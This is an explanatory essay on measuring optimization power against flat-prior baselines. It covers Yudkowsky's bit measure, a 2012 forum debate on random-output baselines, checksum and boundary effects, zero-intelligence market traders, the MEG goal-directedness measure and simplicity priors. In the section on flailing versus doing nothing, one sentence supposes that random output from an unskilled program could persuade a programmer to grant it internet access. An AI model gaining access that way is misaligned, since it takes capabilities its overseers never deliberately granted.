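# Flat priors as a baseline for measuring optimization when a process has no clear outputs

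## The random-output baseline and the objection to it

An optimization process is anything that reliably moves the world toward states ranked higher in some ordering, whether or not it has a mind. For example, a chess program moves games toward won positions, and natural selection moves populations toward organisms that leave more descendants. One way to measure how strongly such a process optimizes is to estimate how likely an equally good result would have been without it. This requires a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimization took place.

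The simplest baseline is a flat (or uniform) prior, which gives every listed possibility the same probability or, in a continuous space, gives equal volumes equal probability. A flat prior is easy to define for a program that can only send signals from a known list, but much harder for a forest fire or a car factory, where it is unclear which possibilities to list and why they should be equally likely. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued over this difficulty in 2012, using a measure that one of the forum's main writers had proposed in 2008.

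### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better and supplies the standard for scoring the process. The other is a measure on the outcome space, the set of results regarded as possible. (A measure, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that assigns a size to each part of a space.) To score a result, one gathers every outcome that ranks at least as high as the actual one, works out what share of the whole space they occupy, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. If *x* is the actual outcome and *P* is the baseline distribution, then

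optimization power of *x* = −log₂ *P*(outcomes ranked at least as high as *x*)

The unit is the bit. Each additional bit means that the baseline probability of doing as well has halved.

Suppose a lock has ten switches, each either up or down, and opens only when all ten are up. A flat prior gives each of the 1,024 possible settings the same probability. If the ordering ranks the open lock above everything else and a process leaves all ten switches up, the probability of doing as well under the flat prior is 1 in 1,024, so the process scores 10 bits. Partial success also gets a score if the ordering has more ranks. Suppose settings are ranked by the number of switches up and the process gets nine up. Eleven settings are at least that good (ten with nine switches up and one with all ten), so the probability is 11 in 1,024 and the score is about 6.5 bits.

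Now keep the lock, the ordering and the fully successful result, and change only the baseline.

| What the switches do without the process | Probability that all ten are up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting is equally likely | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Springs push each switch up nine times in ten | about 0.35 | 1.5 bits |
| Springs push each switch down nine times in ten | 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 bits |
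| A bar joins the switches, so that all are up or all are down with equal probability | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

The same open lock can score anywhere from 1 bit to more than 33 bits, so the choice of baseline determines much of the answer.

Yudkowsky offers a flat prior only as one possibility, for discrete outcomes in a finite space. He asks for "a measure" and remarks that in this case it could consist of just counting the outcomes, which makes the prior flat. For other spaces, he speaks of integrating over the measure but leaves open which measure to use. He also describes the baseline in two ways that need not agree: as a random selection from the space, and as a prior that "describes the unoptimized probabilities". Under the second description, the score reflects how surprised an observer would be by the result if they assumed that no optimization processes were around. The two descriptions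 coincide only if outcomes would be spread evenly over the space without optimization, which is not the case for a lock with springs in its switches.

The post contains a further baseline, which Yudkowsky uses to explain why people find some solutions unimpressive. People tend to assume a base level of intelligence and ask how improbable a solution is for someone who already sees the obvious moves, whereas the formal measure would compare it with a random noise generator. A short summary on the forum's wiki, which *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) reprints, changes the wording again, making the baseline the world in which *that process* is not present. This differs from a world without any optimizers. If one car factory were removed from an industrial country, plenty of cars would still get built, but a country with no optimizers would have no cars.

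Commenters under the 2008 post found cases where counting gives odd results. One pointed out that search spaces are often unbounded, and that enlarging a space need not make a problem any harder. His example was compressing the human genome, where searching all programs under ten gigabytes instead of all programs under one probably makes no difference. But if shorter programs rank higher, the extra programs are all worse than a short solution already found. They enlarge the space without adding to the set of results at least as good, so under a flat prior the solution's score rises by about 72 billion bits.

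Another commenter compared two tasks that each involve printing ten million bits. The first is to print them with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so the score is 9,999,999 bits. The second is to print a file that plays as a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, although the song is plainly harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task really would be harder for someone trying random strings against a tester whose workings are hidden. It looks easy to people because they can see a very short program that solves it. He concluded that human "impressiveness" is a more complicated notion that one should build from the simpler measure. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it means accepting that people do not judge difficulty by a flat prior over strings. Their judgment is closer to a simplicity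 prior, which gives more probability to possibilities with shorter descriptions in a chosen programming language.

Another objection was to using the score as evidence. Yudkowsky held that the measure can be used directly in Bayesian updating, because highly optimized results are strong evidence of optimizers. A commenter replied that the probability of doing *at least* this well without an optimizer is only half of what one needs for the update. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved 100 bits or more, a 10-bit result counts against there being one, even though its baseline probability is only 1 in 1,024. The score therefore measures a result relative to a baseline, and deciding whether an optimizer produced it takes further assumptions.

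### The exchange of 2012

According to the forum's wiki, a solution that would take a million random tries to equal has 19.9 bits of optimization. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a contributor asked what exactly a million random tries meant and whether anyone had a fully defined measure that people agreed on, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

In November of that year Alex Altair posted an attempt to make Yudkowsky's description precise. He imagined listing all the states the world could be in at some later moment, such as the positions and velocities of particles or, in a limited domain, the chess boards that could follow the next move. He assumed a well-justified prior over which state would come next in the absence of the process, ranked the states by the process's preferences, and computed the probability of an equal or better one. Listing the states did not trouble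 him much, but he could not work out what "in the absence of" meant. It could mean that the matter making up the process is gone, that the matter is still there but not acting, which requires defining a null action, or that the process never existed. He found the supposition easier to picture for an AI in a black box than for evolution or a forest fire. He also worried about treating the process as separate from the world, since a real process is part of the states being ranked.

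Altair left this unsolved and went on as if he had a baseline. In the rest of his post, he looked for a formula based on expected utility, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. He tentatively settled on the rate of growth of expected utility divided by its absolute size. Two years later, in *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a forum member called the attempt promising but inconclusive.

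A commenter then proposed getting around the missing baseline by replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI that acts on the world only through a network connection, this means giving every signal it could have sent the same probability and leaving everything else as it is. The resulting futures and their probabilities form the random-output baseline, which represents what "could have been". The same method would work for a brain by giving equal probability to every combination of nerve impulses that could travel down the spinal cord. An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to imagine the process gone, because only its signals change.

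The commenter also liked the proposal because it separates optimization power from physical power. If no combination of signals from the brain would raise a paralysed person's arm, random signals would not raise it either, so the person loses nothing in the comparison. A second commenter, AlexMennen, pointed out that if the paralysis comes from damage to the brain itself, the damage is inside the boundary and does count against the person, so the score depends on where the injury is. The proposer was not much troubled by this, and replied that a man in a prison cell is no less intelligent for having less freedom. That is fair as far as the prison goes, but the score still depends heavily on where one draws the boundary, even for something as compact as a person.

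The proposer's own score was the expected utility of what the process actually did minus the average expected utility over all its possible outputs, so it was measured in units of utility rather than bits. AlexMennen suggested dividing by the standard deviation across those outputs so that the result would not depend on the units of utility. Either version can share a baseline with Yudkowsky's measure, which uses the logarithm of the fraction of random outputs that would have led to a result at least as good.

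A reply, apparently Altair's own, accepted that the idea deserved more exploration but rejected random output as the baseline. It gave three reasons.

**The set of outputs may be impossible to specify.** An output channel is a boundary through which a process affects the rest of the world by sending one of a known set of signals. The objector pointed out that many optimization processes, such as forest fires, natural selection and car factories, have no clear boundary and no such channel. The proposer asked in reply how anyone could define an optimization process without defining its output. On this view, choosing the output is part of defining the process. If natural selection is thought of as producing genomes, a genome can be compared with random DNA; if it is thought of as organizing matter, an animal can be compared with a random clump of matter. The proposer could find no such comparison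 for a forest fire, at least at first, and took this as a good sign, because a concept of optimization that covered everything would be too broad to be useful.

The objector still wanted the measure to cover forest fires, because they consistently turn forests into burnt forests, which is the sort of regularity the concept is supposed to capture. One could count the carbon-based molecules that a fire turns into carbon dioxide, but a person has to come up with that quantity, and the objector wanted a measure that an algorithm could apply without a person's help. The proposer and the objector wanted different things. The proposer's answer is adequate for scoring a process under a description that somebody has already supplied, although natural selection then gets one score as a maker of genomes and another as an arranger of matter. The answer is inadequate for finding optimizers in a world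 that nobody has described yet, because it requires the very description that the measure was supposed to find. The forest fire is the hardest case, while natural selection and factories are easier because each has several plausible candidates for its output.

*Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes a method that may avoid outputs altogether. It takes a set of starting conditions for a system, averages how far the system moves up the ordering from each of them, and measures how far the actual course of events departs from that average. The method doesn't need a channel, so it can be applied to things like bottle caps. One still has to decide which starting conditions to include and how often to sample each, so the question of weights now applies to starting conditions instead of outputs.

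**Equal weights need a justification.** The objector said that random output amounts to a flat prior over the process's outputs, and asked why those outputs should be equally likely. The objector agreed that 1/*n* each is correct if all one knows is that there are *n* outputs. But people usually know more, such as that an AI is sending the signals, though it is unclear how to adjust the weights in response. The proposer defended equal weights by appealing to what it means to choose among options. That defence is best judged where the options are definite, as they are for a program that sends signals over a network cable.

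The worry persists in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), which considers numbering the states of a system by rank, with 0 for the least preferred, 1 for the next and so on, to get quantities out of a bare ordering. The paper says this feels like an "unjustified hack", comparable to putting a uniform distribution on a set when one has no probabilities for its members. Much of the philosophical literature on the principle of indifference concerns the same step, assigning equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to discriminate between them. The standard problem case is a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. Equal weights are easier to defend for a box of gas. The dispute over whether to score evolutionary searches against uniform ones is almost entirely about whether equal weights are justified.

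**Random outputs can be destructive.** The objector's example was a car that jerks around and hits things when its controls receive random signals, whereas a car with no capability at all just sits there. Most random outputs may be harmless, but among those that matter, the damaging ones usually outnumber the good ones, and the imbalance grows as the machinery being controlled gets more powerful. If 999 of every 1,000 random control sequences end in a crash, and the rest end in nothing better than a parked car, then leaving the car parked scores about 10 bits, as much as opening the ten-switch lock.

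The proposer agreed that a car with random controls would crash, but disputed what this showed. On the proposer's account, directing a car with zero intelligence means fiddling blindly with its controls. The car crashes because skilled designers built a machine in which small signals have large physical effects, and a stupid process connected to such a machine should do badly. The two therefore disagreed about what zero on the scale should represent. The random-output baseline sets zero at action without skill. The objector wanted zero to be the status quo, which suggests using a default distribution that assumes the process is absent or inactive. For a robot that tidies a room, the first baseline is flailing, which can do harm, and the second is standing still.

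### Outputs and outcomes

The proposer first misread the objector's point about destruction, taking it to mean that an AI's options were arrangements of all the matter in the universe, so that the baseline would be a randomly shuffled universe with nearly everything in it destroyed. The proposer answered that this would be a type error, like deciding to "be in New York" instead of deciding to drive there, because an AI chooses among the outputs of a routine running inside it. An AI that chose its outputs to a text terminal at random would print gibberish, most of which would leave the world unchanged. The proposer withdrew this reading after the objector brought up the car, but a flat prior over the outputs of a process is still a different baseline from a flat prior over states of the world.

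Suppose a program sends a ten-bit code to the lock, one bit for each switch. If all 1,024 codes are equally likely, opening the lock scores 10 bits. If the two outcomes, open and shut, are equally likely instead, opening it scores 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) distinguishes from the start between the set of actions to choose from and the set of outcomes to achieve. The scores differ for a reason familiar in statistics. *Non-flat implications of flat priors* explains that a prior on one quantity implies a prior on every function of that quantity, and the implied prior may have a very different shape. Here, the outcome is a function of the code together with the rest of the world. The lock's wiring maps 1,023 codes to "shut" and one to "open", so equal weights on the codes become very unequal weights on the outcomes.

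Yudkowsky's measure is defined over outcomes, so counting them as he suggests means using a flat prior over outcomes. The 2012 proposal, which was meant to repair his post, uses a different baseline. Where it applies, that baseline is better informed, because the probability it gives each result depends on how the world actually works. A flat prior over states of the world ignores this. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of the matter in a car factory contain a car, and under a flat prior a factory with its machines switched off would score extremely well just for still being a factory.

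The random-output baseline has this advantage only when there are outputs to randomize. For a process with no output channel, anyone using a flat prior has to define it over something else, such as genomes, temperatures or arrangements of matter, and justify giving equal portions of that space equal probability. The objection about equal weights is therefore harder to answer when outputs are unspecified.

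## A program that acts only through a network cable

Equal weights are easiest to defend for a program in a sealed box with one cable running out of it. The proposer in the 2012 exchange imagined a link that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second. In each second the program can send any of 2^(10^9) signals. That number has about 300 million digits, but the set of possible signals is still clearly defined, because it contains exactly the strings of a billion ones and zeros.

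A list of this size doesn't by itself produce large scores. Suppose a machine at the other end starts when the first 100 bits it receives match a password, and ignores everything after that. One string in 2^100 begins with the password, so a program that starts the machine scores 100 bits. A link twice as fast would allow vastly more strings, but the same share would begin with the password, so the score would stay at 100 bits. The genome-compression example was different because all the extra programs were worse than the solution already found.

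### Why every signal might count equally

One reason to use equal weights is that nothing in a network cable pushes bits towards one or zero. If the signals depart from an even spread, the program is responsible, and we want to score the program. In the lock with springs, a flat prior over settings ignored the springs, which pushed the switches one way from outside the process.

The proposer defended equal weights by appealing to what it means to choose. To choose is to treat a set of actions as options, put them temporarily on an equal footing, and pick the one with the best consequences. Weighting the options by how likely one is to take them would undermine this. A chess player who gives castling extra weight because she expects to castle is treating that expectation as a reason to castle. The true probabilities don't help after the event either, because by then the signal the program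 sent has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. The proposer saw no reason for unequal weights unless somebody could explain what "half an option" means.

The objector agreed that choosing involves pretending one could take any of the options, but "could" does not mean "equally likely". Anyone who knows the box contains a chess program expects it to output legal chess moves, and a billion random bits would astonish them.

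The flat prior is a very poor forecast even here, since a box with a broken program would probably send nothing or keep repeating the same signal. But the proposer doesn't need a forecast. Under equal weights, the score is the share of available signals that would have done at least as well as the one the program sent. That share is a fact about the list of signals, whatever anyone expected. The proposer does need a reason to treat each signal as one option. If two signals have the same effect, they might be two options or one, and the phrase about half an option then becomes awkward for the proposer too.

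### The valve and the checksum

In a simplified case, the cable carries only a single 3-bit command. One of the eight possible commands opens a valve, and the other seven do nothing. A command chosen at random has a one in eight chance of opening the valve, so a program that opens it scores 3 bits.

The proposer's score used utilities. Let an open valve be worth 1 and a shut one 0. The average over all eight commands is 1/8, so opening the valve beats the average by 7/8. Before settling on the standard deviation, AlexMennen suggested dividing by the average utility, then noticed that this makes no sense when the average is zero or negative. It also goes wrong when the average is positive. In the valve example it gives a score of 7, but if both results were worth 10 more (11 for open, 10 for shut), the score would fall to 0.09. The standard deviation avoids both problems:

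score = (utility of the actual output − average utility) / standard deviation

The standard deviation for the valve is about 0.33, so the program scores 0.875/0.33, or 2.65. More generally, if a share *p* of the outputs succeeds, a success scores √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations.

Now suppose the computer's network card adds an 8-bit checksum to each command before sending it. A checksum is a number calculated from the message by a fixed rule so that the receiver can detect errors. The valve's controller discards any message with the wrong checksum. Only one of the 2,048 possible 11-bit messages opens the valve.

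| What gets equal weights | Possibilities | Score for opening the valve | Score in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that the program passes to the card | 8 | 3 bits | 2.65 |
| Messages on the wire | 2,048 | 11 bits | 45.2 |
| The results "open" and "shut" | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |

All three rows describe the same program, card and valve. Counting messages on the wire gives the program 8 extra bits for arithmetic that the card did. This inflates the standard-deviation score more, to 17 times its earlier value, because for rare successes that score roughly doubles with every two additional bits.

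In the password example, adding spare capacity didn't change the share of signals that succeeded, because the receiver ignored the extra bits. An eight-bit checksum adds bits that must be correct for the receiver to accept the message. The flat prior treats each of them as one more thing the program could have got wrong, so measured optimization rises by eight bits per message, even if a simple rule determines all eight. Over a thousand messages, the same rule adds 8,000 bits.

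A flat prior therefore depends on how one describes the possibilities even when engineers can list every output exactly.

### Where the program ends

One repair is to count only what the program itself decides, but the score can then depend on where the computer calculates checksums. Under this repair, the network card is part of the outside world and the program scores 3 bits. Many operating systems have a setting that moves checksum calculations between the main processor and the network card. If the boundary is drawn around the main processor, changing this setting changes the score, even though the valve's controller receives exactly the same messages.

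The commenters of 2012 ran into this problem with paralysis, where the score depends on whether the injury is to the nerves or the brain. Similarly, suppose a fault keeps the valve from opening. If the fault is in the cable, beyond the boundary, all eight commands have the same result. The program's utility then equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so AlexMennen's formula gives zero divided by zero. The sensible reading is that this valve provides no information about the program. If the fault is in the program, so that it can send only the seven useless commands, the average utility over all eight is still 1/8 and the program scores −0.38 standard deviations.

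Both faults score zero bits, because every possible result is at least as good as a shut valve. Yudkowsky's measure never goes below zero, so it cannot show that the faulty program did worse than the average random command.

AlexMennen considered this dependence a drawback, though not a fatal one, while the proposer welcomed it. The valve example mostly supports the proposer, because a break in the cable gives no information about the program. But the argument assumes that everyone agrees on where the selecting happens. People usually do agree when a nerve is severed or a cable is broken, but they could disagree about a checksum that either of two chips can calculate.

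### Flailing or doing nothing

If a program on a cable controls something dangerous, the dispute over the car with random controls applies to it too. The proposer gave another reason for setting zero at random action, which is that reliably doing worse than random also takes skill, directed at bad results. The proposer also thought that a program with no skill would usually gain no power, although a few of the random strings it might print would persuade the programmer to give it internet access.

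The claim about skill is too strong. A program that has crashed and keeps repeating one harmful command will do worse than random every time without aiming at anything. Still, the proposer is right that most of the destruction comes from the machinery, and that operating the controls at random is a reasonable model of acting without skill.

How much the destruction matters depends on the formula. Suppose one of the seven useless commands now blows up the tank behind the valve, an outcome worth −1,000, while the other six still do nothing. In bits, opening the valve still scores 3, and doing nothing scores 0.19 because seven of the eight commands do at least as well. In standard deviations, opening the valve scores 0.381 and doing nothing scores 0.378. The possible explosion lowers the average so much that the two actions look almost equally good. The objector's worry is therefore much more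 serious for the score that uses utilities than for the one that uses only ranks.

The rank-based score also has a problem when most commands are destructive. If six of the eight blow up the tank, one does nothing and one opens the valve, then doing nothing scores 2 bits. A program that stays silent because it has predicted what the other commands would do arguably deserves that score, but a crashed program gets it too. Using the status quo as zero, as the objector prefers, gives neither program any credit, which is right for the crashed one but harsh on the other. The random-output baseline is therefore better for measuring how good the program's signal was compared with the alternatives, while the inaction baseline is better for measuring how much difference the program made.

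On a real cable, the choice of boundary also affects how destructive the random signals are. Such links usually use Ethernet, which attaches a 32-bit checksum to each packet, and the receiving hardware discards packets that fail the check. A gigabit link carries about 80,000 full-sized packets per second. If random bits filled all of them, roughly one in 4.3 billion would pass, or about one every 15 hours, and that packet would still need a valid address and intelligible contents. Random bits on the wire therefore have almost the same effect as sending nothing. If one randomizes valid commands instead, nearly every one of them does something, as with the car given random controls. Moving the boundary from bits to commands stops the checksum bits from inflating the score, but it makes the baseline more destructive.

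### Random traders in a market

The economists Gode and Sunder (1993) ran an experiment of this kind in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. They used a double auction, in which buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices. They replaced the human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers, to find out how much of the market's success comes from the traders' intelligence and how much from the rules of the auction.

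They measured allocative efficiency, the gains from trade that the market achieves as a percentage of the largest possible gains. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value for the good minus the seller's cost. According to *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, a trade takes place at the bid price when a seller asks no more than the current highest bid, and at the asking price when a buyer offers at least the current lowest ask.

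Gode and Sunder used two kinds of random trader. Unconstrained traders could offer prices at which they would lose money. Constrained traders could not, because a buyer drew a bid between zero and her value, and a seller drew an asking price between his cost and some upper limit. This budget constraint alone raised efficiency close to 100 percent, which LiCalzi et al. (2011) describe as similar to the level human subjects achieve. The unconstrained traders did worse.

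A market with four traders shows why the constraint has such a large effect. Suppose two buyers value the good at 80 and 20, and two sellers have costs of 30 and 90. The best result is a single trade between the buyer at 80 and the seller at 30, for a gain of 50. Under the constraint, no other pair can agree on a price, so however random the bids are, the market reaches 100 percent efficiency as long as it stays open until those two trade. Without the constraint, any buyer may trade with any seller. If everyone trades, the buyers' values total 100 and the sellers' costs total 120, so the market loses 20 and its efficiency is −40 percent.

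Both kinds of trading program act at random, and the constraint changes only the range of prices they draw from. Human traders would look almost useless compared with the constrained programs but quite capable compared with the unconstrained ones. A score can therefore depend heavily on which random outputs the baseline allows, even when the outputs are only prices.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, independent of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. They called the constraint "the market discipline" because they held that the market prevents traders from breaking it. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* argues that the constraint isn't part of the auction, since an auction doesn't normally stop a buyer from paying more than a good is worth to her. Buyers avoid such prices because they want to make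 a profit, so the supposedly mindless programs already contain some profit-seeking. The paper also argues that prices in the simulations do not converge, contrary to Gode and Sunder's claim.

This is the same problem as with the network card. If the rule against trading at a loss is part of the market, traders add very little. If it is part of the traders, it is a large part of their skill, and the constrained programs are a poor model of zero intelligence. The critics have the better case, because a rule that depends on each buyer's private value is hard to regard as a feature of the auction, which handles only bids and asks.

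### Comparing a policy with a uniform guess

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use equal weights differently in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing uniformly among its options.

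The main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

1. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) Here these policies all have the form "go towards the cheese with probability *q*".
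2. Pick the policy in this family that best predicts what the mouse does, which is the one with *q* = 0.8.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual moves. In natural logarithms it is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50.
4. Subtract the same quantity for a uniform guess, which is ln ½, or −0.69.

The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the natural-logarithm equivalent of one bit. In general,

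MEG = max over *q* of the average of Σ (log *q*(decision) − log 1/*n*)

where *q* now stands for any policy in the family, *n* is the number of options at each decision, and the sum runs over all decisions.

Making each policy as random as possible follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committed distribution that satisfies the known constraints. If the only constraint is a list of options, that distribution is uniform. MEG therefore uses the flat prior twice, as the starting point for the goal-based predictions and as the baseline they must outperform.

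For the valve, MEG matches the earlier scores. A program that always opens it gets the equivalent of 3 bits if its decision is one of eight commands, 11 bits if it is one of 2,048 messages, and 1 bit if it is whether to open the valve. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can depend on whether one describes a decision or its target with a binary variable or a fine-grained one. They recommend reading MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score may mean only that one looked at the wrong variables.

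This reading gives equal weights a better justification than they had in 2012. The uniform policy is now one of two hypotheses, and MEG measures how strongly the behaviour supports the goal-directed hypothesis over it, so nobody has to believe that the box would otherwise have sent noise. But beating pure randomness is a low standard, because mindless systems are often perfectly regular. If the valve program has crashed and is stuck on the command that happens to open the valve, it still scores the full 3 bits. The mouse example avoids this problem because the cheese moves. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese only half the time, no policy in the family predicts its behaviour better than a uniform guess, and it scores zero. Changing the command that opens the valve from trial to trial, and letting the program see the change, would expose the crashed program in the same way.

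MEG doesn't change when one shifts or rescales the utilities, so it meets the requirement that led AlexMennen to the standard deviation. It is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect, which matches the proposer's view of a severed nerve. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. This fits the proposer's remark that doing reliably worse than random takes skill, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative sign.

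"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it towards them. MEG fell towards zero as the agent's policy became more random. MEG with respect to the goal also fell, even for the best possible policy, when the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. More policies did well with the larger goal, so doing well was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. For the same reason, a valve that opened on four commands instead of one would lower the program's score from 3 bits to 1.

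If nobody knows the goal, MEG can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. In CliffWorld, this search kept the score high as the goal region grew, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and its behavior therefore fit a utility function that rewarded only those. But the search has to exclude goals about the system's own actions. Any program that always sends the same signal perfectly optimizes for sending that signal, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would tell us little.

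*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps random performance as the zero but changes the top of the scale. A model scores 1 if it performs as well as its capabilities allow, and less than 0 if it does worse than random. The tasks involve stacking blocks, and the capabilities include measuring a block's height accurately. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the capabilities it has.

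The checksum hardly affects scores on this kind of scale. Suppose a program could open the valve every time but does so only half the time. On a linear scale, it scores (0.5 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125), or 0.43, when the baseline is a random command, and 0.50 when the baseline is a random message on the wire. Both baselines are near zero, so the difference between them changes the score little. But the scale no longer reflects how hard the task was. A program that always opens the valve and one that always supplies a 100-bit password both score 1, provided that each is capable of it. The method also needs a separate estimate of capability, and a score above 1 means that the estimate was wrong.

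*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether any such measure can be objective, and concludes that a score for goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. This is partly right for the program on the cable. Once everyone has agreed on a channel and an ordering, the share of signals that would have done as well as the one sent is as objective as any other count. But agreeing on them can be hard, as the table of scores for the valve shows.

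### Drawing random policies from short programs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, keeps the comparison with random behaviour but doesn't require the behaviour to be uniformly random. Her definition appears in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that contains the agent itself. The definition randomizes whole policies, each of which settles what the program would send after anything it might receive. One draws a policy from a baseline distribution and asks how likely it is to do at least as well as the policy that the program actually follows:

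*g* = −log₂ *P*(a random policy does at least as well as the actual one)

This is Yudkowsky's formula with policies in place of outcomes. The definition requires a baseline, which it leaves open, and a prior over how the world might be. The suggested choice for both is a simplicity prior.

One can build such a prior by tossing a fair coin to choose each bit of a program, in a language that can express any computation. The language has to mark where a program ends, so that no program is the beginning of another. A particular program of 50 bits then has probability 1 in 2^50, and one of 60 bits is about a thousand times less likely. A policy's probability is the total for all the programs that produce it, and the shortest of these usually contributes most. Because the coin tosses are equally weighted, this method still uses a flat prior, but over the text of the programs instead of the signals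 they generate.

Replacing the flat prior with a short-program prior largely solves the checksum problem. Suppose the valve needs a new 3-bit command on each of 1,000 occasions, with no pattern to the commands. A flat prior gives 3,000 bits for getting them all right if one counts commands, and 11,000 if one counts messages on the wire. A short-program prior gives about 3,000 bits for the commands plus the length of the checksum rule, which might be only 200 bits because the program needs to contain the rule only once. If the same command works on all 1,000 occasions, a program of a few dozen bits is enough and the score drops accordingly, while the flat prior still gives 3,000 or 11,000 bits.

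A second reason to use a prior that favors short programs applies when the program's goal is unknown. Kosoy's approach is to look for a goal that the program serves well relative to the length of the goal's description. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long sends a million bits, and consider the contrived goal of sending exactly those bits. Describing this goal takes only about 1,000 bits, because the description can include the program itself. Under a flat prior over signals, the program scores a million bits for achieving the goal, or about 999,000 after subtracting the description length. Any program with a long enough output would therefore count as a very strong optimizer of whatever it happened to do. Under a simplicity prior, a random policy matches the program with probability at least 1 in 2^1,000, so the program scores at most 1,000 bits, and the contrived goal gains nothing once its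 description length is subtracted. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the same problem by restricting which variables a goal may mention.

The drawback is that scores depend on the choice of language. Program lengths in any two suitable languages differ by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one can be run in the other by attaching a translator. If the longer of the two translators takes 500 bits, a score can differ by roughly that much between the languages. This hardly matters for behaviour that takes a million bits to describe, but it is far more than the 3 bits for opening the valve once. Opening the valve would score almost nothing in a language with a one-symbol instruction for the command that opens it, and could score hundreds of bits in a language that makes the command awkward to write.

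In practice people tend to choose a language that looks natural, such as Python. A mathematical argument supports some preference for short programs. No more than a thousand programs can each have a probability of at least one in a thousand, so in an infinite list of programs the probabilities must eventually shrink as the programs get longer. But within any finite stretch of the list, longer programs could still be more probable than shorter ones, and the argument gives no reason to use a fair coin or any particular language. Nobody can compute the prior exactly either, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish running.

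Kosoy's framework also limits which goals one can score. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she wrote that the strongest objection to it is that its monotonicity principle seems to conflict with human preferences. Under this principle, no goal can rank an outcome lower because more computations are running. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never a disadvantage. This problem comes from the surrounding theory, and one could use the formula for *g* without that theory.

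For a single command on a cable, the flat prior remains the better choice. It requires agreement on a boundary, which engineers can at least inspect. A simplicity prior requires agreement on a language, and choosing a different language could change the result by more than the entire score. The case for a simplicity prior is stronger when the record of behaviour is long or nobody has specified the goal, because a flat prior then gives a higher score to output just for being longer.

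## A factory, and the cubes it makes

A car factory has no single output channel. Lorries bring in steel, glass and paint, and over a day the site sends out finished cars, scrap, hot air, waste water, wages and traffic. To score the factory, someone has to decide which of these effects count as part of the result.

Suppose an assessor gives the factory marks from 1 to 8 for its cars, its cleanliness and its effect on the town, and one day's work earns 8, 2 and 6. If only the cars count, just one of the eight possible results is as good as the actual one, so a flat prior gives 3 bits. If cleanliness counts too and results are ranked by total marks, 28 of the 64 combinations are at least as good and the score falls to 1.2 bits. Adding the town raises it to 1.7 bits, because 162 of the 512 combinations total at least 16, as the factory's marks do. The day's work is the same in all three calculations.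 Widening the output enlarges the outcome space and requires a new preference ordering, since anyone who counts the waste has to say how much waste a better car is worth.

In the comments on Altair's post *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), the person who proposed random outputs advised defining the process in whichever way best helps one understand the world. This is sensible up to a point, since a manager comparing two shifts can count cars and an environmental regulator can include the waste. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* helps somewhat with the manager's narrower definition, because it treats a Toyota Corolla as an optimized object based on its instrumental value, meaning its usefulness for getting other things people want. This gives an ordering of cars, but not a list of the things that the same steel and glass could have become.

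### Ten parts in ten slots

In the simplest version of that list, the factory assembles one product from ten different parts, each with its own slot, and the product works only if every part is in the right place. If the possibilities are the 3,628,800 ways to put one part in each slot, a correct assembly scores 21.8 bits. If each part may go into any slot, even an occupied one, there are ten billion possibilities and the same assembly scores 33.2 bits.

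Only about one in 2,756 of the free placements puts exactly one part in each slot, and the extra 11.4 bits are the credit for achieving that. Whether the factory deserves this credit depends on what keeps the parts apart. If the slots are too tight for a second part, their shape is responsible, much as the network card was responsible for calculating checksums. But somebody at the factory presumably designed the slots. The smaller number is a reasonable score for the workers on the line, and the larger one also gives some credit to the designers.

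There is no obvious place to stop. If each part can also sit in any of 24 orientations, as a cube can, the score rises by another 45.8 bits. Or suppose the parts and the finished product can be anywhere in the building. One part can then be anywhere, and the other nine have to be in the right positions relative to it. Moving the factory into a building twice as long, wide and high would add about 27 bits, three for each of the nine parts, although everyone does the same work as before.

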